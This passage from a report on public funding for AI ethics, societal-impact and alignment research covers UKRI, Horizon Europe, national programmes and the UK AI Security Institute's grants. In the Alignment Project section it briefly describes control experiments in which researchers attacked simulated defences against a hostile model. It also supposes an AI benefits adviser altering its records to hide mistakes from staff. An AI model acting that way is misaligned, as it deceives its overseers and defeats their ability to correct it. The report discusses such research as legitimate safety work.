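Across the whole programme, RAi UK counts 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy, as of August 2025. These figures come from Researchfish, a system in which grant holders report their own achievements. They are a useful record of activity, but they can't show how much of this work would have happened without the programme. The amount of further funding is also unclear, because the annual report gives £1.9 million in future funding, based on Researchfish data, and elsewhere an estimate of at least £3 million in follow-on funding.

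Companies, including Amazon, make up 57% of the organisations that RAi UK has worked with. The programme's plans for 2026 put economic growth first and NHS adoption of AI next. A programme can help hospitals adopt AI and also find out when they shouldn't, but its staff will find it harder to do both if funders judge them by how well they help hospitals adopt it.

### BRAID and the humanities

BRAID has £15.9 million for 2022 to 2028. The University of Edinburgh leads it, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

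BRAID's fellowships pair individual researchers with organisations outside their university, so that a philosopher or a designer can work on a real problem facing a company or public body. Its demonstrators are larger projects that try out responsible approaches to AI in practice. The programme has also run a joint call with humanities researchers in the United States.

This design responds to a common complaint that ethics research produces principles nobody uses. But a fellow who depends on a host organisation for access will find it easier to ask how the host should use AI than whether it should. Even in the humanities, the case for funding rested partly on economic growth. When the arts council looked for someone to direct a responsible AI programme, UKRI asked for a vision of how responsible approaches could "enable innovation, stimulate economic growth and deliver wider public benefit".

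BRAID is still better suited to normative research, because a humanities council can fund work whose only product is an argument. The engineering council can justify a study of fairness by pointing to the resulting software, as NSF did with its Amazon programme.

### The 2026 framework

In February 2026 UKRI published a strategic framework for AI, under which it will direct more than £1.6 billion at the field between 2026 and 2030. It expects to spend more on AI through its other programmes. The framework has six priorities:

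- developing AI technology and its foundations
- using AI in research
- skills
- innovation and adoption
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and infrastructure.

UKRI sets three goals for responsible AI by 2031. Regulated sectors should be using AI systems whose safety, fairness and accountability have been tested and can be demonstrated. Evidence from UKRI-funded studies should have helped policy, regulation and "public trust" adapt to AI. And the UK should be a joint leader on global standards for "safer, greener AI".

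To reach that goal, UKRI plans programmes that bring together researchers, regulators and users of AI. It will support technical research and what it calls social measures, and work with other countries on standards. It will also give AI projects in general the tools and training to work responsibly, "mandated where appropriate". The tools and training could have the widest effect, since they could reach a robotics laboratory that would never apply for an ethics grant. But money spent training roboticists to follow good practice doesn't pay for research on what good practice is.

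None of these goals is about choosing which values AI should have. UKRI uses the word "alignment" once, in the foreword, which lists it with environmental impact and malicious use among several issues to "take account of". UKRI describes fairness and accountability as properties that a system should demonstrably have, and does not suggest that people disagree about what they require. A normative project could probably compete under "social measures for effective and responsible deployment", but the applicant would have to present it as help with deployment.

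The goal about public trust has the same weakness as NSF's hope that its fairness projects would broaden acceptance of AI. Good evidence might show that people trust some systems too much. The goal's wording allows trust to adapt in either direction, but the rest of the framework is about adoption.

UKRI gives more attention to research on AI's effects, which is spread over several priorities. It wants to study how AI is changing research, how businesses change when they adopt AI, and what stops them from adopting it. Most of these questions are about explaining or encouraging adoption, and few are about the people affected by AI.

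The framework gives no budget for any of the six priorities, so it does not show how much responsible AI will receive. In August 2026 UKRI was still promising on its website to publish a delivery plan "shortly". One early call, from the engineering council in March 2026, was for a laboratory for fundamental AI research, worth up to £32 million over six years according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. That maximum is about as much as UKRI first announced for the whole of RAi UK.

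### About 2% of the AI budget

Without a budget for the responsible AI priority, the best available comparison is between the two existing programmes and UKRI's planned spending on AI.

| | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAi UK | £35 million | May 2023 to March 2028 | £7.1 million |
| BRAID | £15.9 million | 2022 to 2028 | £2.7 million |
| UKRI's targeted AI spending | £1.6 billion | 2026 to 2030 | £400 million |

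Together the two programmes average about £9.8 million a year, or 2.4% of £400 million. If UKRI's share of the original RAi UK award was £25 million, the proportion is closer to 2.1%.

Both programmes began before the four-year period covered by the £1.6 billion, and both are due to end in 2028, about halfway through it. If they continue at their average rate, they will spend about £20 million in the two financial years from April 2026, which is 1.2% of the four-year sum. UKRI may start something new in 2028. It is also unclear from the framework whether the £1.6 billion includes money already promised to the two programmes.

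The percentage is too high as a measure of research on values and social effects because RAi UK also pays for start-ups and software, but it leaves out grants from UKRI's open competitions. Other public bodies contribute too, including the AI Security Institute, which gives its own grants, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has supported work on how groups make decisions. Even so, the two programmes would have to be several times larger to reach 10% of UKRI's targeted AI spending.

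### The AI Economics Institute

The government set up an institute outside the research councils for research on AI and jobs. The AI Economics Institute, launched on 8 June 2026, is a joint body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024.

The institute has two main tasks, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Its staff will collect and analyse data on how AI is affecting productivity, employment and growth. They will also model how possible paths for AI would affect the whole economy, so that ministers can see which policies would work under several of those paths. They will look at whether the gains reach different regions, income groups and generations. The institute took over the science department's Future of Work Unit and will commission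 some research from outside.

This research is almost entirely about how AI affects society. The institute does not set policy, and its economists can measure how the gains from AI are distributed without having to decide who should receive them.

The institute's advantage over a university team is its access to data. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn has already supplied data to the Future of Work Unit. The institute will also explore what tax and survey data the government can make available to researchers.

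Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which make the models, have promised less. In a joint statement, they committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people use AI, including by building on what they have already published, but they did not commit to sharing any particular data. The arrangement relies on goodwill, whereas Benkler wanted governments to apply pressure.

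The institute's independence from government is also a concern. Current policy questions will shape its research, which should make it useful, and it will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. An economist there who finds that a government scheme has failed may need a government official to select the result for publication, while a university economist could publish it without that step.

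### After the science department

In July 2026, six weeks after the institute's launch, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished one of its two parent bodies, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and split the department's work three ways. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while digital services and online safety went to the culture department. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

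The government's fact sheet doesn't name UKRI, but later events show that BIST oversees it. *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that MPs asked at a hearing on 21 October how UKRI would pay for a £1 billion promise by the prime minister. The science minister, Chris McDonald, and a BIST director general answered for UKRI's budget.

The people who set Britain's AI strategy now work in a different department from those who oversee its research councils. BIST's stated purpose is to support innovation, from basic research to growing companies. A study of what AI should value does not obviously fit anywhere in that range, although UKRI's councils can still fund one.

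### The October 2026 package

The Treasury announced new money for AI on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year to lead the UK's work on how AI will change jobs and industry and how the country should prepare. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute.

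The £23 million comes to about £7.7 million a year, and it may be part of the £10 million, so adding the two could count the same money twice. Even at £7.7 million a year, one institute for the economics of AI gets slightly more than RAi UK has each year for all its work, including health, policing, law and education.

Both are small compared with the rest of the package. EconoTimes adds up the listed items to £621 million, a total the government did not give. Security accounts for £415 million of this, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for work on biological threats. The economics institute gets just under 4% of the total.

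The Budget was less favourable to research in general, because it cut departments' capital budgets, which include research and development, by a further 1% for the three years from 2027–28 (Coe, 2026, *The Budget*). An earlier cut of the same size brings the total reduction to 2%.

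## What do the European Union and other governments fund?

British researchers can also apply to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, because the UK is an associated country. The programme has €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes work programmes that set out its calls for proposals and the results it wants from each. The last one, for 2026 and 2027, accounts for over €14 billion of the total, according to ResearchConnect's *European Commission Adopts €14 Billion Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-27*.

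Many of the calls on AI come from two of the programme's six themed clusters. Cluster 2 covers culture, democracy and society, and Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. The Commission chooses the subjects for cluster calls, while researchers applying to the European Research Council (ERC) choose their own.

### What it takes to join a cluster project

According to the University of Cambridge's *2026-2027 Horizon Europe Funding Opportunities*, a guide for its own researchers, most cluster projects need at least three independent organisations from three countries. Successful bids average eight to 12 partners, and the application can exceed 100 pages. Cambridge advises inexperienced researchers not to lead a bid and warns that a proposal is unlikely to succeed unless it precisely matches the scope and results the Commission specifies.

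These rules suit comparisons between countries better than they suit normative research. Under them, a philosopher who thinks the Commission has asked the wrong question can't study a different one, and she will usually be one of ten partners in a project that someone else designed.

### AI and democracy in Cluster 2

*Cluster 2*, a presentation by Lenders for the Commission, puts the cluster's budget at about €697 million for 2026 and 2027. That is roughly 5% of the work programme.

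The cluster's largest call on AI, which closes on 23 September 2027, covers the effect of AI, "cyberviolence" and deepfakes on equality and democracy. The Commission has set aside €20 million and expects to fund five projects at €3.5 million to €4 million each. If eight to 12 partners split a project's grant equally, each would get about €290,000 to €500,000.

Every project has to contribute to four results, which Morazzo (2026), in *Opportunities for Researchers from the Social Sciences and Humanities in Horizon Europe*, sets out:

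- better understanding of how AI affects equality, political participation and public trust
- the uptake of policy frameworks for trustworthy AI, in line with the EU's AI Act
- more media literacy, with tools to prevent, detect and limit online harm
- stronger academic research on AI, through more collaboration with industry and better access to computing power and data.

The €4 million grant is small for this much work. A team could spend all of it on the first item, research on societal effects. The second has room for normative research, since the Commission wants ethical considerations built into the frameworks. But the AI Act already sets many of the obligations, so an ethicist would mostly work out how to meet them. The same team also has to explore deepfake-detection methods that governments, media organisations and the public would adopt.

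A smaller call, on elections, closed in September 2026. It has a budget of €12 million and, according to Université Grenoble Alpes, will fund three projects. In a late draft of the work programme, *Culture, Creativity and Inclusive Society*, the Commission wants teams to give policymakers the knowledge to regulate digital technology in elections and to help the bodies involved adopt guidelines. It also wants more transparency in campaigns that use AI, "achieved through requirements for AI system audits, data disclosure" and openness about algorithms.

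The Commission's draft already assumes that audits and disclosure should be required. They may well be good policy, but a team that found that voters ignored the disclosures, or that audits missed the worst abuses, would still have to explain how its project contributed to requiring them. The draft also invites applicants to consider subjects as far apart as gender stereotypes in AI-generated entertainment and cryptography that could withstand a quantum computer. Applicants will hear in February 2027 whether they have won funding, so there are no findings yet.

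Six of the cluster's topics for the two years appear, mostly from their titles, to be largely about AI. Their budgets total €76 million, about 11% of the cluster's money and 0.5% of the whole work programme. Two of the six, worth €20 million together, are mainly meant to help artists and cultural businesses use AI. Of the others, one is about a fair market for creative work in the age of generative AI, and one is about AI in nursery and primary schools.

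The Commission has also changed how reviewers score proposals' impact, in Cluster 2 and elsewhere. Reviewers used to consider the likely scale and significance of a project's contribution. Now, Lenders explains, they judge whether applicants have a credible path to the specified results and a good plan for communicating and using them. This should help small, careful studies, because applicants no longer have to promise large effects. The change also ties the score more closely to results that officials specified in advance.

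### AI agents in Cluster 4

On 15 January 2026 the European Commission opened two funding calls for digital technology worth €307.3 million, according to *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The larger call, worth €221.8 million, covers "trustworthy" AI and data services, as well as quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds. The other €85.5 million is for AI agents, robots and new sensing materials.

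The smaller call includes €38 million for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Commission expects to give each project about €19 million, enough for two projects. According to *Destination 3*, a set of briefing notes on the Slovenian government's website, the winners must make agents more autonomous, robust and reliable by improving how they plan, remember and reason. They must also show several agents working together effectively. Each team starts from little more than a concept and should finish with technology that works in a realistic setting.

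Some of this overlaps with technical alignment research. An agent that filled in benefit claims would need these improvements, but neither team has to consider whether it should serve the claimant or the office when their interests differ. The notes encourage interdisciplinary teams "combining the necessary technical expertise", so a team of roboticists and software engineers would qualify.

| Call | Cluster | Budget | Projects expected | EU money per project |
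|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections in the digital context (2026) | 2 | €12 million | 3 | €3.5–4 million |
| AI, cyberviolence and deepfakes (2027) | 2 | €20 million | 5 | €3.5–4 million |
| Next-generation AI agents (2026) | 4 | €38 million | 2 | About €19 million |
| Human–AI collaboration at work (2027) | 4 | €30 million | 5 | €4–6 million |

A single agents project will therefore cost more than all the research in the elections call, and almost as much as the five deepfake projects together. Engineering is expensive, and a study of elections doesn't need the same computing budget as a new AI system, but the gap is still wide. The €307.3 million that the Commission offered on one day in January is four times what Cluster 2 will spend on AI in two years, although that sum also covers quantum computers and virtual-reality headsets.

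The word "trustworthy" is also a poor guide to what the larger call funds. Its topics include €45 million for generative AI in aerospace, drug development and telecommunications, and €18 million for factory robots. The briefing notes for the generative AI topic list what the Commission does not want to see, ending with "LACK OF AMBITION!" and a lack of drive from industry. A similar list for a virtual-worlds topic includes "unethical or unsafe solutions". The call requires applicants to meet ethical conditions but is not meant to fund research on ethics.

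In 2021, one part of Cluster 4 was called "A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies". The corresponding part of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) drops the word "ethical" and is called "Digital and industrial technologies driving human-centric innovation". Four of its five topics are about virtual worlds, and the fifth is about technical standards.

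The cluster does pay for safety research. In 2027 it will offer €44 million to develop frontier AI that is "safe and computationally efficient", which is also technical work.

### Where the Commission requires social scientists

Horizon Europe is supposed to include the social sciences and humanities in every cluster. The Commission therefore "flags" certain topics, which researchers can search for on its funding website. In most flagged topics outside Cluster 2, applicants have to show an "effective contribution" from these disciplines and involve experts in them. In principle, this rule could bring a philosopher or a sociologist into every large AI project.

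Morazzo's guide, compiled in January 2026, covers the flagged topics and a few others that may need social scientists. It lists six in Cluster 4, and none is about AI itself. One is a €39 million topic on hardware for virtual worlds, such as headsets and touch sensors, where applicants must involve social scientists. The guide omits both the AI agents topic and the €30 million topic on human–AI collaboration "for the workforce of the future", even though the latter seems an obvious subject for a sociologist of work. Social scientists may still join those projects, but they will have to persuade the engineers to include them.

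The best-designed requirement for an AI project is in the energy cluster, where the Commission wants algorithms that forecast supply and demand so that neighbours can share electricity. The topic belongs to a pilot on "societal readiness", which requires the team to include social scientists and use their expertise when setting the project's objectives. Applicants must also investigate the needs and concerns of the groups that the technology may affect. This comes close to asking, before the system is built, whose interests it should serve. The Commission's stated reasons are less open-ended, because it expects the exercise to increase uptake and build trust in the results.

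Cluster 4 also offers €2 million, out of a €319.6 million call for industry, for two projects that bring social scientists and humanities scholars together with companies. The researchers are to address "companies' specific needs", which include understanding customers, legal requirements and routes to market. The Commission also mentions social and cultural inequality.

The standard wording that comes with a flag requires a contribution and expertise but sets no minimum share of the budget for the people who provide them. A consortium could satisfy it with one law professor and a modest budget for workshops. The partners divide the grant among themselves. Cambridge suggests that no partner should usually take more than 40%, but this doesn't guarantee any partner a minimum share.

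The Commission seems dissatisfied with how it measures this. It monitored the integration of these disciplines in Horizon 2020, the previous programme. In 2026 it offered €3.5 million for a project on cooperation between them and the natural sciences and engineering, whose required results include a "new, common, comprehensive" framework for monitoring integration. Applicants will learn the outcome in February 2027, the last year of Horizon Europe. The framework will arrive too late to affect most of the programme's spending on AI, though it could show where the money went.

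### The European Research Council

ERC grants avoid most of these constraints. A single researcher applies with a host institution, without needing a consortium, and reviewers judge only the proposal's scientific quality. Cambridge recommends the ERC for fundamental research and the clusters for work closer to use. Research on normative questions is far from any product, so the ERC suits it best among the EU's programmes.

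Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, used an ERC grant of about €2.5 million to study what happens to legal protection when computers apply the law. Her project, Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law, ran from 2019 to 2024. Written law has to be interpreted, which gives people room to contest a decision. When an office turns a rule into code, the program applies one interpretation automatically, and the person affected may have no room to contest it. Her team of lawyers and computer scientists also produced an online guide to legal technologies, which compares the makers' claims about each product with the evidence they offer and considers how the product could affect legal protection.

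The project bears directly on the benefits adviser, because a claimant who is told she is not eligible needs to know which rule the adviser applied and how to dispute its reading of that rule. No cluster call for 2026 or 2027 addresses this problem as directly, and Hildebrandt could pursue it without waiting for such a call.

The drawback is that the ERC has no plan for research on AI and values. It funds such work only when somebody proposes it and wins against competitors from unrelated fields, so several good projects may start in one year and none in the next. Nobody has to coordinate the projects. In May 2025 the ERC's governing council welcomed an offer of money for larger and longer grants, which would help with questions that take more than five years to answer.

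### The argument over the programme from 2028

Some European funding for research on AI's effects will continue after Horizon Europe ends. Research funders and ministries from 23 countries, led by Poland's National Science Centre, are setting up a partnership on "social transformations and resilience". They expect it to run from 2027 to 2034 with a budget of €185 million to €200 million, of which the EU would pay about 30%. They plan at least six calls for proposals. One of the partnership's four themes is the future of work, including how new technologies affect jobs and the quality of work, and eight years is long enough to follow workers through several generations of AI. The other themes are welfare, education and climate policy, so AI will get only part of the money.

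The future of Cluster 2 is less certain. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, with a much larger budget of €175 billion. The proposal would end the present clusters and tie much of the research that consortia now do to the priorities of a new European Competitiveness Fund. A smaller part of the programme would deal with society.

Organisations representing the social sciences and humanities want a protected budget for their disciplines because they fear that a programme built around competitiveness will treat those disciplines as a service to engineers. The opposite view is that social scientists would have more influence inside the large technical projects, and that separate funding keeps them away from the people who build technology.

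The second argument would be stronger if integration had worked better so far. The Commission currently requires social scientists in the design of headsets but makes them optional for AI agents. The energy pilot suggests that integration can work when the Commission specifies what social scientists should do and when. Until that is normal practice, a separate budget, even one of only 5% of the total, is the safer way to ensure that someone studies AI's effects on democracy.

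### Ten years for ethics in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has made some of the longest commitments to normative research on technology. Its Gravitation programme funds groups of universities for ten years, after a competition open to every discipline. Two of the winners work on values and technology.

In 2019 a team led by the philosopher Philip Brey of the University of Twente won €17.9 million for a research programme called Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies. Few other public programmes of this size centre on a philosophical question. The researchers study technologies that unsettle the moral ideas people use to judge them. An artificial womb complicates the idea of birth, and a social robot that seems to have feelings makes it less clear who can be wronged. If AI changes what people mean by responsibility, designers can't simply build the existing concept into a system.

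The second team, led by the law professor Natali Helberger at the University of Amsterdam, won about €21 million in 2022 for Public Values in the Algorithmic Society. Its lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists study automated decisions in justice, health and the media. They ask which public values are at stake in each sector and how institutions can protect them. The project combines normative research with research on societal effects, so that findings from each can correct the other.

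The two grants total about €39 million. That is a little under €4 million each year, about as much as a Cluster 2 project gets over its whole term. The Dutch researchers can train several cohorts of doctoral students and adjust their research as the technology changes. A team that planned its work in 2019 could not have foreseen that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots, but it still had most of its grant left when that happened.

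### Norway, Australia, Japan and China

In September 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least one billion kroner over five years for research on AI and other digital technologies. Effects on society were one of three main subjects from the start, alongside the technologies themselves and their use in innovation. In June 2025 the Research Council of Norway chose six centres to fund. They include one on trustworthy AI and one on creativity, both led from the University of Oslo, and one at the University of Bergen on how people and AI learn together. The centres are too new to have produced much.

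Australia has concentrated its funding in the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. In 2020 the Australian Research Council began a seven-year grant of A$31.8 million to the centre. Contributions from universities and other partners bring the total to about A$71 million. The centre brings together lawyers, media scholars, social scientists and computer scientists.

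One of its projects studied advertising on Facebook without needing the company's permission or access to its systems. Online advertisements are hard to study because each person sees a different selection, so the researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook. The team could then search this collection for patterns, such as who was seeing advertisements for gambling or alcohol. The method records what a system does to people but can't reveal why, so it is much better suited to research on societal effects than to finding out what aims a company has given its AI.

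Japan began funding this research earlier than most governments. In 2016 RISTEX, the part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency that funds research on science and society, started a programme called Human-Information Technology Ecosystem, which supported projects on how people and information technology should adapt to each other, including work on law, ethics and employment. RISTEX and UKRI later ran a joint call on AI and society, which led to six British–Japanese projects. One compared ideas of privacy, agency and trust in the two countries, and another examined AI designed to read people's emotions in public places.

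These comparisons matter for normative research. A British team working alone might assume that its idea of privacy is universal and recommend that engineers build it into systems used everywhere. A Japanese partner can point out the mistake early, but a company that sells the same system in both countries still has to choose between the two ideas of privacy.

In China, scholars of AI ethics can apply to the National Social Science Fund, which the Communist Party's propaganda department oversees. The fund's subject guides for applicants have included the ethics and governance of AI. An ordinary grant is about 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), which is enough to support a scholar writing a book but not a large survey or experiments on an advanced model. The fund classifies awards by discipline, so projects on AI ethics are spread across philosophy, law and Marxist theory, which makes a national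 total hard to establish.

The party's role also affects what applicants are likely to propose. Research on how AI should reflect socialist values fits the fund's purpose, but a study of whether the party should choose those values would have little chance of being funded, however good the reviewers thought it was.

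## What do national AI safety institutes fund?

Since November 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes. Most of these institutes test models or coordinate policy, and only a few pay outside researchers. They can run experiments on advanced AI models that cost more than a small grant to one scholar can cover. Such experiments often need the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

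| Institute | Main work | Research it pays others to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models, research on safeguards | Alignment Project, Systemic AI Safety grants, Challenge Fund |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Sponsoring and coordinating research | C$27 million programme run by CIFAR, a research charity |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Testing models, advising government | Contribution to the UK's Alignment Project |
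| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) | Testing models, developing standards with companies | No regular grants |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research at Nanyang Technological University | Mainly joint projects |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Coordinating ministries, publishing guidance on testing | No regular grants |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Contracts for technical help |

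An institute that gives no grants may belong to a larger body that does. The US centre is part of NIST, which shares the cost of TRAILS with NSF. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which funds research through Horizon Europe.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the largest of these funds, the Alignment Project. It launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. New backers had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

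The institute received more than 800 short expressions of interest, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). They made up at most 7.5% of applicants and 59% of shortlisted teams.

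The £27 million total averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. The average cash grant may be lower, because the total may include computing credits. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also received computing time and advice from the institute's staff.

These sums are large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) compares the original £15 million (about $20 million at the time) with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. (Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, a news publication.) The £27 million for one round is almost four times what RAi UK spends in an average year.

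The grants are also short. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. It wanted work to start within about two weeks of a signed agreement, and one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. Six-month grants make little use of governments' ability to wait longer than companies for results.

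### "Our collective security"

In *Our priority research areas*, the institute challenged applicants to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Researchers call work on the former "AI control". In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, describes its early control experiments. Researchers simulated a developer's defences against a hostile model and then attacked them. They had to invent the defences because no developer had any in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to defend against hostile models.

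If the AI benefits adviser began altering its records to hide its mistakes from staff, a control project might design a monitor to detect the changes, while an alignment project might look for a way to train the adviser so that it never started making them. Neither project would examine whether the office had given the adviser the right instructions.

The institute wants AI that "follows human intent", but it doesn't say whose intent. This matters less for the disasters that the fund is meant to prevent, because people who disagree about benefits mostly agree that an AI system should not disable a power grid. The institute also accepts non-technical proposals, so a political theorist could apply if she showed how her work would help with one of the two challenges.

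### What the winners are doing

Several projects apply ideas from other sciences. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a result the designer wants. They will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", since engineers can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with a person. For instance, a supervisor could give the benefits adviser a claim, erase its memory of it, give it the same claim again and compare the answers.

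LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another part tracks where information came from and how far to trust it. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden aims.

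Canada pays for four more projects through the same fund. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to find.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, an adviser that answered a million questions could still fail about 300 times. Testing it a million times would narrow the range but might cost too much. Statisticians have other tools for rare events, such as testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate. Jiang thinks researchers who evaluate language models use these tools too little.

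Her work would help an office that wanted to know how often its adviser gave a disastrous answer, but someone would have to define "disastrous" before she could count such answers.

### The companies' money

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its £27 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Anthropic was one of the first backers and Microsoft joined in February 2026, but the government's announcements don't include a figure for either company's contribution. The other backers include philanthropic funders, UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian institutes.

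Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sell the kind of system this research is about. They would gain from a technical method that made such systems safer, and could lose from evidence that nobody should build the next system yet. So Benkler's complaint about Amazon and NSF, that a company was helping to frame research on its own conduct, also applies here.

The British rules protect researchers less than NSF's did in one respect. Amazon could not see the proposals to NSF's Fairness in AI program, whereas *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". It did not explain how much a funder's score would count towards the final decision.

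Some advisory board members' ties to AI companies and a grant recipient raise a separate concern. The AI Security Institute says the board guides the fund's direction and research focus. Its members include Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also a member, and the non-profit he founded won a grant.

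The institute has published procedures for handling conflicts of interest, which it says it considers from the first stage onwards. Research sponsors who help applicants with their proposals cannot judge those proposals, to avoid "advocacy bias". A separate panel assesses the full applications and makes recommendations, and a selection board decides. These rules are sensible for choosing between proposals, and they may well have kept Bengio away from LawZero's application. They do less to prevent conflicts of interest in the choice of subject, where advisers have most influence.

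OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) that its grant did not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of projects the fund could support, from a pool that experts had already reviewed. At the average of £450,000 per project, the grant would pay for about 12. OpenAI's claim about selection is believable because applications closed in September 2025, five months before it announced the grant. The money therefore cannot have shaped the subjects on offer or the proposals. That reasoning does not apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which backed the fund from the start.

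Grant holders own any intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. This should help useful methods spread, including to the companies that helped pay for them. NSF and Amazon had a similar arrangement.

The institute depends on AI companies for access to their models as well as for grant money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models for testing. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days. The institute would therefore have reason to stay on good terms with the companies even if they didn't fund its grants.

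### The missing second round

When the government announced the first winners in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason for the change, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

Staff departures may be part of the reason there has not been another round. Irving left in 2026 to start a non-profit for alignment research, and *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes a new organisation that includes researchers from the institute's Alignment Team. That team advised grant holders, so losing some of its members could have made another round harder to run. This is a guess, as neither Irving nor the institute has publicly linked the two. The extra £120 million that the Treasury gave the institute in October may make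 a later round possible.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that the institute should not become a research funder, because this could easily overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. The first round does seem to have taken a lot of staff time, with 101 shortlisted teams to advise. Irving's experience, however, suggests that the institute should fund research. He once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, and he now calls this "a bad take". He thinks the companies' safety teams work within a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outsiders are needed to try the rest.

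Both could be right, because a research council could run the competition while the institute advises on which proposals would be most useful. The institute's first grant scheme worked roughly this way.

### Grants for a society that uses AI

The Systemic AI Safety grants come closer to research on societal effects, because they were for studies of what happens when organisations put AI into hospitals, courts, banks and other systems that people rely on. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* (2024) reports initial funding of £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. The first 20 projects received up to £200,000 each, which would total the full £4 million if all received the maximum.

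More than 300 teams applied, so at most 6.7% succeeded. UKRI's engineering council and its innovation agency ran the assessment. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, the institute says over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82 applications, which an expert panel then assessed. The institute made the final choice.

One grant went to two Oxford researchers, the philosopher Ruth Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, for a project called "AI and Hard Choices". AI systems often compare options by scoring them, so one option must be better than another, worse or exactly equal. Chang has long argued for a fourth possibility, in which two options are "on a par".

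Imagine a jobseeker who asks the benefits adviser whether to take a job near her children or a course that would lead to better pay, and who thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £10 in wages should decide it, but for most people it wouldn't. A system that only compares scores would recommend the job if it scored even slightly higher, whereas one that could represent parity might tell her that the evidence doesn't decide the question and leave the choice to her. The project therefore studies what an adviser should value as well as how to build one.

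The second example is a study of AI's effects. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, received a grant to study how people could use AI-generated disinformation to stir up disorder during security incidents. In the hours after an attack, the public wants to know who did it, but the police have confirmed very little. AI's effect on disorder is hard to measure because false rumours started riots long before AI could generate content.

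Other teams studied AI in judicial decisions, training for union members on the risks of AI at work, and local government's use of AI. The institute expected "crucial insights" from the 20 projects within 12 months. Neither its announcement nor its *Grants* page includes findings from Chang and Hawes or from the Turing team, so there is more evidence about which subjects the institute chose than about what the research produced.

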